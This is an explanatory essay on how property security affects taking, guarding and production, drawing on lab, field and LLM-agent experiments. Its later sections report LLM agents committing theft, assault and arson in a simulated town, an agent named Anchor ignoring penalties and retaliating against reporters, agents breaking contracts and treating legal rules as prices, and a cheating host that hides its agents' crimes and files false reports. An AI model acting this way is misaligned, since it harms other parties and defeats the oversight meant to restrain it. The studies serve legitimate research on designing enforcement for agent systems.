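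The government almost eliminated predation, and production doubled. But people shifted most of the time they had spent on taking to guarding, which rose fivefold. Guarding took this much time because the predators were so effective. If a unit of predation had been only a quarter as effective as a unit of defence, producers could have stopped it with about a fifth of their time.

The students who acted as governments also tested how much security was necessary. Each at some point cut defence from 80 to 70 percent, hoping that everyone would keep producing, but between four and eight of the ten players chose predation. This is good evidence that the cut caused the predation, because the same people faced the same payoff table and only the level of defence had changed. It also shows that a small loss of security can greatly increase predation near the point where it becomes profitable.

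Groups without a government followed the theory less closely, mainly because producers guarded too little. In one group, producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and on average 8.5 of the ten players were predators. Twice in that session all ten chose predation, so there was nothing to take. Producers in this group may have neglected defence partly because the incentive to guard was weak. Duffy and Kim note that a producer lost much less in earnings by guarding too little than by choosing to produce instead of prey.

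The experiment had only three groups of each kind, too few to show how often such breakdowns would happen. It also does not show whether the government had to compel anyone. Players without a government had to guess how many others would prey and how much producers would defend, and a government removed the second uncertainty. Duffy and Kim suggest testing a government that only recommends a level of defence, which would separate the effect of advice from that of compulsion.

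### Groups that make their own property

The students in Duffy and Kim's experiment could not talk to one another. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) created a small economy in which people could specialize and trade, but could also freely take one another's goods. If everyone were selfish and considered only their next move, they would take whatever they could.

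Some groups nevertheless came to respect property. Their members organized themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone benefited from avoiding theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration of the experiment in which some students took one another's items while others used a chat room to joke, coax and scold them into playing fair.

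In some versions of their experiment, Kimbrough and colleagues also gave people ways to protect their own goods. On average, this made outcomes worse. Grossman and Kim's model doesn't predict this, since strong enough defenses bring peace in their model. Private protection may have reduced people's need to reach an agreement with the rest of the group, or it may just have used up resources.

Letting people form alliances doesn't reliably move them from taking to making. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) describes an experiment in which people could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could also form groups and pool what they had, but they cooperated no more than those who had to act alone.

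In other experiments, people moved away from taking even though there was no outside enforcer. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let people give resources away, try to take them, or resist such an attempt at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking but over time shifted to exchanging gifts, which the instructions had not suggested. People had plenty at different times, so each could gain by helping the other through a bad period.

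Apparent theft can be a form of trade. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* reports that people in five of six sessions invented a convention of "mutual taking", in which they exchanged goods by letting each other take them. This was not appropriation in the sense used here, because both sides consented. A researcher who only counted how often people took things could not have told this trade from theft.

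In another experiment, described in Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, people in three separate villages had to build a trading network to import a good available only abroad. Those whose property had earlier been unprotected were worse at specializing and at using long-distance trade. Insecurity may therefore continue to reduce production after the threat has gone, because people have not built the relationships that trade requires.

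### Watchmen on Kenyan farms

Laboratory experiments can measure taking and guarding exactly, but the stakes are small and a session lasts an hour or two. Dyer (2023), in *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime*, tested security on farms in Migori County, Kenya. Farmers there mostly grew maize. Many said they would like to grow tomatoes, melons or kale, but that thieves would pick them. They expected most thieves to come from their own village, and fewer than half were confident they could identify one.

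Dyer recruited 585 farmers in 76 villages and randomly chose villages where the farmers would be offered a subsidized watchman for six weeks. The watchmen were Maasai, a herding people with a reputation as good guards, and the project paid about 90 percent of their wage. Because the villages were chosen at random, later differences between the two groups were probably due to the watchmen. Of the farmers with the offer, 87 percent hired a watchman, compared with 15 percent of the others.

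The farmers with the offer reported less theft. They were also 12 percentage points more likely to say they had spent more time away from the farm, and 14 points more likely to say they had given more land to crops for which security was a concern. The value of their output per acre was about 15 percent higher.

This is the most useful single study of the question because it measures all three effects. Taking fell and investment rose, but total guarding did not fall. Watchmen protected the average treated farm for nearly four additional weeks, so farmers could do less guarding themselves. Society gained because specialists took over the guarding and farmers had better uses for their time.

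The higher yields came mainly from crops that thieves were unlikely to steal. Dyer thinks farmers could tend these crops more because they no longer had to stay near the vulnerable ones. A study of only the commonly stolen crops would have missed much of the benefit.

Watchmen also seem to have protected the neighbours. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that theft fell even on unguarded farms in the same villages. It found no evidence that theft moved to nearby villages, though the study could have detected only large shifts. The watchmen therefore worked more like Lojack, a hidden car tracker that deters theft generally, than like visible burglar alarms, which can divert thieves to other targets. Farmers with watchmen were also half as likely to have had disputes with neighbours about interference on their farms.

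A single farmer would still not have profited from hiring a watchman at the full wage. The watchman would have cost about $142 in wages and $30 in transport, while some of the benefit went to other farms. The street guard in the earlier example posed the same problem, and Dyer suggests that villages might do better to arrange security together.

Most of these results rely on what farmers told interviewers. The farmers knew whether they had been offered a watchman, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The trial also covered only one growing season, so it cannot show whether farmers would later plant trees or make other investments that take years to pay off.

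### Land titles and fences

Between 1996 and 2003, the Peruvian government gave property titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, many of which previously had no legal claim to the land they lived on. A family without a title might keep someone at home to guard the property. In a 2007 article, Erica Field found that titles led people to work more hours and to do more of their work outside the home, and that adults' work partly replaced children's.

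Families with titles may differ from those without in many other ways, so Field did more than compare their working hours. She used the programme's arrival in different areas at different times, and compared squatters with neighbours who already had titles and had little to gain from the programme. If something else, such as a local boom, had caused the increase in work, it should have affected both groups. Her evidence supports the explanation that families had less need to guard their homes, although a title can also change a family's behaviour in other ways.

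Richard Hornbeck's 2010 article examines how barbed wire affected farm investment on the American Plains. Cattle could wander onto unfenced farms and eat the crops, and wooden fences were expensive where there were few trees. Barbed wire made fencing affordable in those places but made less difference in counties with plenty of timber. Hornbeck compared the two kinds of county as barbed wire spread between 1880 and 1900. Where wood was scarce, land values, settlement and land improvement rose more, and farmers shifted towards crops that most needed protection.

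Barbed wire greatly reduced the resources needed for a given level of security, much as weaker weapons do in Grossman and Kim's model. It is also closer to prevention than to a legal right, because it physically keeps cattle out. The comparison between counties would be misleading if something else had favoured counties with little wood at the same time.

Formal titles do not always bring such gains. *Wealth Destroying Private Property Rights* lists places, including Ghana, Madagascar, Cambodia and Peru, where creating private land rights had doubtful benefits or caused losses. Hanan Jacoby and Bart Minten (2007), whom it cites, compared titled and untitled plots farmed by the same households in Madagascar, so differences between households could not explain the results. Titles had no significant effect on investment in a plot and little effect on its productivity or value.

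A title adds little security if neighbours already respect a family's claim, or if no court will enforce the document. So a new law or registry is not by itself evidence that claims have become safer. The Kenyan trial is more convincing because it measured how secure farmers felt as well as what they grew. Creating titles also takes surveyors, records and officials, and as with Demsetz's boundaries, a right is not worth creating if it costs more than it adds.

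Formal rights can also reduce taking where nobody enforces them. In 2010 and 2011, Benin surveyed land and registered titles in 294 villages chosen by public lottery, while another 282 kept their customary rules. In *Strangers' property*, Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli (2024) visited 32 of these villages about ten years after the lottery. They let each participant take up to ten tokens, worth about $0.85 in total, from an anonymous person in another village who could not resist or retaliate.

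Fabbri and colleagues found that people from villages with land titles took about 12 percent less from strangers than people from villages without them. The returns to taking were the same in both kinds of village, so the contest model with fixed motives cannot explain the difference. The difference was largest among people who owned registered land and had easier access to the courts, which suggests that experience of formal property changed their behaviour. But the researchers found no significant effect on honesty or general altruism and could not trace the difference to a single cause.

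### What insecurity costs whole economies

Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates for entire regions and countries, many of them far above the costs of taxation (0.5 to about 2.5 percent of GDP) and trade barriers (up to 0.2 percent) given earlier. The upper end of the taxation range, which comes from Martin Feldstein, may be too high. His estimate implies that raising one more dollar through a general increase in income tax rates does $2 of additional harm, while later research puts this harm at about 20 cents.

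| Source of insecurity | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Conflict in an average affected country | 13 percent of GDP, cumulatively over ten years |
| Civil war, by the same method | 20 percent of GDP |
| Growth of the mafia in two regions of southern Italy, 1975–2007 | 16 percent of GDP per person |
| Terrorism in the Basque Country, 1980s and 1990s | about 10 percent of GDP per person |
| Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, cost to the United States alone | $4–6 trillion in total |

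Skaperdas and Vaidya convert the last figure into an annual cost of 1.25 to 2 percent of American GDP, assuming a 5 percent interest rate. America's share of the cost of two wars abroad may thus have been comparable to the entire efficiency loss from its taxes.

Paolo Pinotti produced the Italian estimate by comparing the two regions with a "synthetic" region, a weighted average of other places that approximates how the two would have developed without the mafia. He attributes the loss to lower private investment, which makes his estimate more informative about security than most figures for wars. Those figures also include deaths and destroyed buildings, which can impoverish a country even if nobody changes how much they steal, guard or invest.

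Researchers found that twenty-five years after the Vietnam War, heavily bombed areas of Vietnam were no different from the rest of the country in poverty, infrastructure or education. Skaperdas and Vaidya take this as a sign of how much good governance helps recovery. The finding also suggests that continuing insecurity may do more long-term damage than a single episode of destruction.

Poor growth also makes civil war more likely, so simply comparing countries at war with countries at peace would overstate the economic damage war does. Comparing each country with similar ones reduces this problem but does not remove it. These estimates establish that insecurity does great economic harm, but they can't show how much production would rise if a government made property, say, 10 percent safer. The trials and experiments are much better evidence on that.

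### Which findings apply to software agents

The laboratory results on taking probably carry over best to AI agents, because they depend mostly on payoffs. In the last ten rounds of Duffy and Kim's sessions without a government, people who chose predation were choosing the more profitable role, given their own forecasts, 78 to 96 percent of the time. An AI agent that pursues its own payoff should also prey less once production is more profitable.

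Producers followed expected profit less closely. By their own forecasts, only 13 to 55 percent of their choices were the more profitable option, so many of them would have expected to earn more as predators. Some may have misread the payoff table, and others may have disliked taking. Software that always chooses the higher payoff would not show this restraint, and might need more security than people do to keep producing.

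The predicted outcome without a government requires seven people to take and three to produce. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions may all choose the same role, much as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. If all ten take, nobody produces anything. A system of identical agents could therefore break down more often than Duffy and Kim's groups did, although different prompts or some randomness would reduce the risk.

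The field results on guarding do not apply directly to AI agents. A Peruvian parent could not watch the house and work across town at the same time, and a Kenyan farmer had to stay near the kale. One copy of an agent can guard files while another writes code. But both copies use computing power, so guarding still reduces production when the computing budget is fixed. The size of the effect would depend on how much computing the guarding takes, which cannot be estimated from data on working hours in Lima.

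Kenyan farmers chose their crops partly out of fear of thefts they had never experienced. Software agents can respond to a stated risk without feeling fear. For instance, Grok's willingness to break a contract changed when Huang and colleagues told it whether the contract would be enforced. A designer may therefore have to provide security and also make the agents believe in it.

The evidence from farms about investment is harder to apply to agents, because an agent that stops running at the end of a task never benefits from its investments. It is more relevant to the people and companies that own agents, who do have a future to plan for. They may have to decide, for example, whether to build a tool on a shared platform where others might copy it or lock them out.

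Simulations give a final reason for caution. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* also tested simple software agents, tuned to imitate people in an economy with protected property. When theft became free, the agents no longer predicted what people did, because they had no way to develop a convention of mutual taking. Once that convention was added to their options, they adopted it and their behavior matched people's again. The incentives had not changed, so the effect of insecurity on the agents depended on which alternatives to theft were available to them.

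## Refusing an act or punishing it: experiments with AI agents

A platform can stop its agents from stealing by refusing to carry out a theft, which works whatever the agent wants. It can also penalize the thief afterwards, but this deters only agents that weigh the penalty against the gain. In 2026, researchers compared the two approaches with LLM agents in a simulated town and a simulated market. Refusal did better in both, but punishment had little chance to deter agents in either experiment.

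### A town whose software can refuse a crime

Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not get the program behind Emergence World, so they built their own version of the town from its published prompts, rules and logs. Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, lived there for two or three simulated days. Each agent took one turn an hour and chose among 39 tools, including four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers picked Grok as the hardest case because every agent in the original all-Grok town had died within four days.

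Study 1 compared several sets of rules, with three runs of each. With no enforcement, agents committed about 12 crimes per run. When agents signed every action into a shared record that nobody used, they committed about 9 per run, no clear difference given how much the runs varied. In the "strict" version, the software checked each action and refused all four types of crime. It blocked 87 attempts, and no crime took place. One of the three strict towns still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy.

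Study 2 repeated the strict version five times, again with no crimes. The design guarantees this result, since an agent cannot commit a crime with a tool that does not work. More informatively, the agents attempted only 37 crimes across the five runs, whereas agents with no enforcement committed 191. The prompt in the strict runs stated that the software would refuse crimes, and most agents in those runs hardly tried.

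Study 1 also included a version that allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run of this version, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, much as takers in the earlier example turned to fraud when theft was blocked. A refusal rule therefore has to cover every harmful act.

### Penalties in the same town

Study 2 also gave agents a reason to commit crimes. A punch or a threat now earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a thief could take up to 40 credits. Victims and witnesses could report crimes at the police station, and an offender incurred a penalty as soon as a report against it succeeded.

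Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested two kinds of proof, witness proof and a signed record. With witness proof, a report of a real crime succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over that kind of crime. The rate was 49 percent for intimidation, 30 percent for punching, 21 percent for theft and 6.5 percent for arson. With the signed record, every report of a real crime succeeded. Study 3 repeated both versions but let agents file reports from anywhere.

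Each row of the table gives totals for five runs, which lasted three days each in Study 2 and two days each in Study 3. One column excludes an agent called Anchor, which committed most of the crimes.

| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, penalties with witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
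| Study 2, penalties with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, penalties with witness proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, penalties with signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2, there was more crime with penalties than with no enforcement. This is weak evidence that penalties cause crime, because the runs varied widely, with 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes in the five runs with the signed record. Retaliation may explain part of the increase, since offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them. Study 2 also barely tested punishment, because agents had to go to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16 percent of crimes with witness proof and 4 percent with the signed record.

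In Study 3, agents reported about a third of all crimes. The signed record proved 92 percent of the reports, compared with 42 percent for witnesses, and crime was lower with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. But after 49 of the 57 penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within an hour. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run, when the offender had little time to offend again.

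### How high the penalty had to be

Hyland-Wood and colleagues give a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common crime. The offender gained 80 points from it and lost 210 if a report succeeded. If agents report a third of crimes and every report succeeds, the expected penalty is 0.33 × 210, or about 69. With witness proof, it is 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34. Both figures are below 80, so the offender could expect a net gain.

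With the same numbers, crime would have been unprofitable if the product of the report rate, the chance that a report succeeds, and 210 had exceeded 80.

| Proof | Expected penalty at a report rate of 0.33 | Report rate at which crime stops paying | Penalty at which crime stops paying, at a report rate of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | 69 | 0.38 | 242 |
| Witnesses | 34 | 0.78 | 499 |

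With the signed record, intimidation would have been a losing choice if agents had reported only five more crimes in every hundred, or if the penalty had been only 15 percent larger. With witnesses, agents would have had to report nearly four crimes in five for the same result. In Study 2, the expected penalty with the signed record was only about 9 points, because agents reported few crimes.

A calculating thief would therefore have kept stealing in every version of the town. The experiment confirms that a penalty smaller than the gain doesn't deter, as Becker's condition already implies, but it doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a penalty larger than the gain. It also shows a practical advantage of refusal, which works without a victim's report and exposes nobody to retaliation.

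### One agent committed most of the crimes

Anchor was the "conflict mediator" from Emergence World, whose role description told it to manufacture conflict. It committed 90 percent of the crimes in Study 2 and 86 percent in Study 3, where it also received 54 of the 57 penalties. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a drawback. The finding that penalties do not change behaviour therefore mostly reflects one role description. The finding still matters because the owner of a real agent could write a similar description, and only refusing its acts stopped Anchor.

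The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 when witnesses could prove reports and 9 when the signed record always could. In Study 3, they committed 28 with witness proof and 11 with the record. These numbers are small, and the wording of the prompts alone could have reduced crime. Agents in the signed-record version read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be.

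Hyland-Wood and colleagues also came close to testing the returns from crime directly. In six runs, they switched off the effects of Influence, which removed most of the reward for a punch or a threat. Compared with matching runs, crime fell in three and rose in three. A fall overall would have been good evidence that agents respond to returns. But because Anchor committed most of the crimes, this result, too, is weak evidence about agents in general.

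The researchers had an interest in the outcome because two of the three designed the protocol that kept the signed record, and all three designed the rules that refused crimes. They registered their hypotheses before each study and published all the runs, which makes it hard to hide unwelcome results but does not remove the effect of design choices such as a penalty of 210 points. They also did not measure how much refusal hindered honest agents. The software blocked four tools that were useful only for crime, whereas the gate that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested on office and banking tasks sometimes blocked useful work. Refusal also relied on an honest operator, since a host that cheated in a later study let its own agents' crimes through.

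### A market in which traders could keep the goods

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, by Eugene Ng and Bingquan Shen, compares more ways of preventing and punishing theft. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods. Each agent could make only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped both for goods it needed would earn 6 − 2 = 4 points. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents were prompted to maximize their own points and told they had no obligation to cooperate.

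The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. In all of them, traders could send messages, and in one they could do nothing else to protect themselves. The other seven each added one of the following:

- a mediator that carried out a swap when both sides chose to use it
- the freedom to cut ties with a trader and ask for new partners
- an automatic regulator that fined and then suspended traders who cheated often
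- contracts with a penalty of 6 points for breach
- a public reputation score
- a court that charged 1 point to hear a complaint, took 5 from a guilty trader and gave 3 to the victim
- private sanctions, in which a trader could pay 1 point to take 3 from anyone else

From round 51, Ng and Shen added simple programs that always kept the goods. There were 4 at first, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151. The table gives the points earned by the average honest trader.

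| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

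The mediator came first because neither side could cheat in a swap it carried out, and using it was free. Traders sent it 58 percent of their trades. It was the only arrangement under which honest traders earned more in each successive period, even as the cheating programs multiplied.

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. They attribute the poor result of private sanctions to the second-order free-rider problem, in which each trader leaves the expense of punishing to others. This cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had used the sanctions, the traders who had them should have done about as well as those with messages only, but they earned 43 percent less. They were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. Perhaps they did use the sanctions, each of which removed 4 points from the market, or the extra option made them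 trade less.

It is also puzzling that the court's fee and its fines for false complaints would discourage traders from using it, as Ng and Shen think they did. The judge could check complaints against a public record of trades, so a cheated trader could expect to pay 1 point and receive 3.

Punishment did not always fail. The automatic regulator's rules included a fine for traders who had cheated in more than 40 percent of their recent trades. Before the cheating programs arrived, traders under the regulator earned exactly as much as those with messages only, but in the last 50 rounds they earned 36 points more. Unlike the court and the private sanctions, the regulator did not depend on a victim to file a complaint or spend points. Reporting was the weak point in the simulated town too, so automatic detection may matter more than the choice between refusal and punishment.

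These comparisons are fragile because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. The 7 percent gap between contracts and messages alone, for example, could easily be chance. The experiment also put punishment at a disadvantage, because the cheating programs kept the goods however they were punished. No fine could have deterred them, just as no penalty deterred Anchor.

### Why contracts worked in one experiment and not in another

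Contracts did slightly worse than messages alone in this market, but they did best in CoopEval, where Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. On a scale from 0 (the payoff if everyone defects) to 100 (the payoff if everyone cooperates), the models scored 7 without any help. They scored at most 32 when they could see how new partners had behaved before, 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70 with a mediator and 80 with contracts.

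A contract in CoopEval is a list of payments that depend on what each player does. Each agent proposes a contract, the agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it. Software then makes the payments, so in Becker's terms the chance of a penalty is 100 percent, and the agents can make the penalty as large as they need. In the public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did.

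This is better evidence than the simulated town on whether LLM agents respond to returns. The same models nearly always defected when defecting was profitable and mostly cooperated when a guaranteed payment made it unprofitable. So punishment can change what agents do if it reliably exceeds the gain from defecting.

In the market, agents could always trade without a contract. To use one, they had to propose, review and sign it before exchanging any goods, while goods spoiled at 20 percent a round. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were rejected and 725 expired unanswered. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, agents broke 708, or 21 percent. The penalty of 6 points was worth two units of a good, so breaking a contract for more than two units may have left an agent better off. Honest traders also gained little from enforcement against partners who would have delivered anyway.

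Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages only. But they earned only 7 percent less with contracts, so the average trade must have been worth much more. Contracts seem to have slowed trading, but the model probably wasn't the cause of the delays, since the same model used the mediator without difficulty.

Two other experiments support this explanation. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two players in a board game need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. They can negotiate one contract before the first move, and in some versions software hands over the promised chips whenever a player reaches a square the contract covers. These contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

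Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied catering contracts that nobody enforced. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling agents not to break contracts, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents earned much less.

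Contracts therefore help most when one agreement covers many acts and software carries it out. Such a contract is much like refusing an act, because a player who has agreed to hand over a chip can no longer keep it.

### Whether agents will punish one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents would punish one another when punishment was not automatic. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, each member had 20 extra tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or to take three away.

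If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, a token in the pot returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it, so an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which makes free-riding unprofitable. But each agent would do better to leave the punishing to the others.

Models trained to reason at length before answering often avoided both contributing and punishing. OpenAI's o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. Its written reasoning included the point that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. The four models without this training never contributed so little. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in the original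 experiment.

Reasoning does not fully explain the difference. One version of o3-mini, also a reasoning model, always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models defected in one-off games even without reasoning. The models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested are also old, and two of them played only one game each.

All the models preferred rewards to punishment, while people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. *Outraged AI* (2025), however, reports that several models, including DeepSeek-V3, punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did and were less influenced by what it cost them. DeepSeek-V3 also ran the traders in the market, so any reluctance to punish there may have come from the instruction to care only about their own points.

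Agents may also punish the wrong party. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models of some sizes punished higher contributors more, which would discourage contributions. A platform that relies on agents to police one another would have to check whom they punish as well as how often.

### Agents that respond to a stated penalty

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied penalties directly. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer cartridges. An environmental rule required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest supplier without a certificate charged $2,800, and the cheapest with one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The prompt mentioned either no fine, a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely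 audit.

Once the prompt mentioned a fine, some models responded much as Becker's offenders would. When the prompt said that the law required a certified supplier, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in all trials if the prompt mentioned no fine, in 34 percent with the small, unlikely fine, and in all trials with the large, likely one. Naming a weak penalty apparently led the model to treat a legal duty as a price. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

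When the models were told only that a regulation existed, the small fine cut compliance from 60 to 8 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 71 to 20 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent when it was also told that another company had been fined. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B mostly obeyed the rule regardless of the fine.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a later Grok model because Grok 4.1 Fast, which ran the original all-Grok town, was no longer available. Given their results, Anchor's indifference to penalties probably came more from its role description than from a general inability of Grok models to take penalties into account. However, their experiment tested whether the model would break a purchasing rule, which is not the same as taking from another agent, and the fine would have fallen on the company. In the prompt with the small fine, an audit was also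 unlikely, so the model may have responded to the weak enforcement as much as to the fine itself.

### An experiment on the returns from taking

None of these experiments varied the returns to making and taking while agents divided their effort between the two. The basic contest model suggests a simple test in which each agent gets 100 units of computing time per round to divide between making and taking. In one version, no output is protected. In another, the software protects half of each agent's output. In a third, it protects nothing, but for each unit of time an agent spends on taking, it transfers one unit of that agent's output to the other agent.

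With decisiveness at 1, the model predicts that selfish agents will spend 50 units on taking in the first version and 25 in each of the other two. Agents that respond to returns should therefore cut their taking by about half under either rule. If agents take because of a role description or a habit from training, neither rule should change their behavior much, and only complete refusal would stop them.

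Researchers could then make the penalty uncertain and test amounts above and below the point at which taking stops yielding a net gain. In the simulated town, with a third of crimes reported and proof certain, they could compare penalties such as 150, 210, 300 and 500 points. Crime should fall sharply between 210 and 300. They could also compare a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 points with a one in two chance of losing 200. The expected loss is 100 points in both cases, so a difference in behaviour would show whether certainty matters more than severity to AI agents, as it seems to for people.

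The experiment should include several models and give the agents neutral role descriptions, with a character like Anchor only in a separate version. Researchers could separate the effect of proof from the effect of announcing it by telling all agents only that a report may succeed, which is true whether the report relies on witnesses or a signed record.

Such an experiment would need many more runs than these studies had. If the number of crimes varied as much from run to run as it did in Study 2 with the signed record, the experiment would need about 60 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall by half. Spreading the crimes over more agents would probably reduce the variation, because the total would no longer depend on what a single agent happened to do.

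## Who restrains the enforcer and who receives the rights

Blocking crimes worked in the simulated town because an honest operator ran the software. But an operator that can block any agent's actions can also exempt its own agents from the rules, just as a king can use his army against robbers but also against his subjects. Secure property also gives people something new to compete for, because a secure claim is worth more than an insecure one and somebody has to decide who gets it.

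### Why a bandit might protect his victims

In 1991, the economist Mancur Olson gave a hopeful account of how selfish rulers behave. A roving bandit takes everything because he doesn't expect to return. A "stationary bandit", who robs the same people every year, gains more by taking only part of what they produce and keeping other bandits away. He may even build roads, since richer subjects pay more tax.

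Suppose subjects produce 100 a year as long as the ruler takes only 40. He can take 40 every year, or seize all 100 once, after which nobody produces anything. If he values next year's income at δ times this year's, taking 40 a year is worth at least as much to him as seizing everything when 40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 0.6. A patient ruler with δ = 0.9 takes only 40. But if rivals have an even chance of overthrowing him each year, his effective δ is only 0.45, and he seizes everything.

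Skaperdas and Vaidya think real rulers often face this problem, because the income from ruling attracts challengers. Even a ruler who expects to stay in power may not want his subjects to prosper. Merchants who grow rich may demand a share of power, and rebels can use new roads to reach the capital. President Mobutu of Zaire reportedly told Rwanda's president that he had ruled for thirty years without building a single road. James Robinson's review of twentieth-century dictatorships suggests that rulers who hoped to found dynasties, and so had the longest horizons, were the most predatory. A king who respects property also cannot bind his successor to do the same.

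Competition between protectors does not solve the problem if they compete by force. In Konrad and Skaperdas's 2012 model, rival lords can use up everything that shared protection saves. Suppose shared protection saves a village 40 a year compared with private guards, and a lord can charge the villagers the full 40. The lords then fight over that income, which is a prize from outside, as in the earlier contest model. With decisiveness at 1, two lords use up 20 of it in fighting and ten use up 36. The villagers pay 40 however many lords compete, so they are no better off than with private guards.

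### Law and divided power

Modern states have far more capacity to coerce people than the kingdoms Olson had in mind, because pre-modern states usually spent less than 5 percent of national income. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that modern states can nevertheless make credible promises about property because they divide power. A parliament has to approve taxes, independent courts settle disputes, and civil servants follow rules that leave them little discretion.

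In the example above, suppose the ruler can seize the 100 only if a parliament of property owners agrees. The owners would refuse, so the ruler cannot seize it even if he is impatient or expects to lose power soon. This restraint may also benefit him, because subjects who trust it will invest more. But the restraint depends on the parliament having different interests from his, since a parliament that expected a share of the loot would agree to the seizure.

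Such restraints take a long time to develop. The English Parliament took almost all of the seventeenth century to establish even the beginnings of an effective check on the Crown. In the United States, presidents appointed almost all federal employees until reforms in the late nineteenth century created a professional civil service. Good laws are not enough either. Colombia's laws are apparently good, but insurgencies and land grabs by gangs and paramilitaries displaced more than 3 million rural people.

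This history makes divided power a plausible explanation for secure property but doesn't prove it. Rich countries can afford better courts, so wealth may partly explain why their enforcers are restrained. Software makes it possible to change only who checks the enforcer.

### A host that cheats

In their rebuilt town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents at random among three organisations. Organisation C got four of them, including Anchor, the agent told to create conflict. In one version, C hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record. An agent's action took effect only if the software of both other organisations accepted it, and no organisation had a say in reports against its own agents.

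C was honest in half the runs and cheated in the rest. The researchers programmed the cheating, so the agents did not choose it. When it cheated, C let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and filed a false report every four hours against an innocent agent from another organisation. The table gives totals for five runs of two simulated days each.

| Who checks actions | Organisation C | Crimes | Crimes blocked | False reports upheld |
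|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| C alone | Cheats | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations | Honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| All three organisations | Cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed about real crimes.

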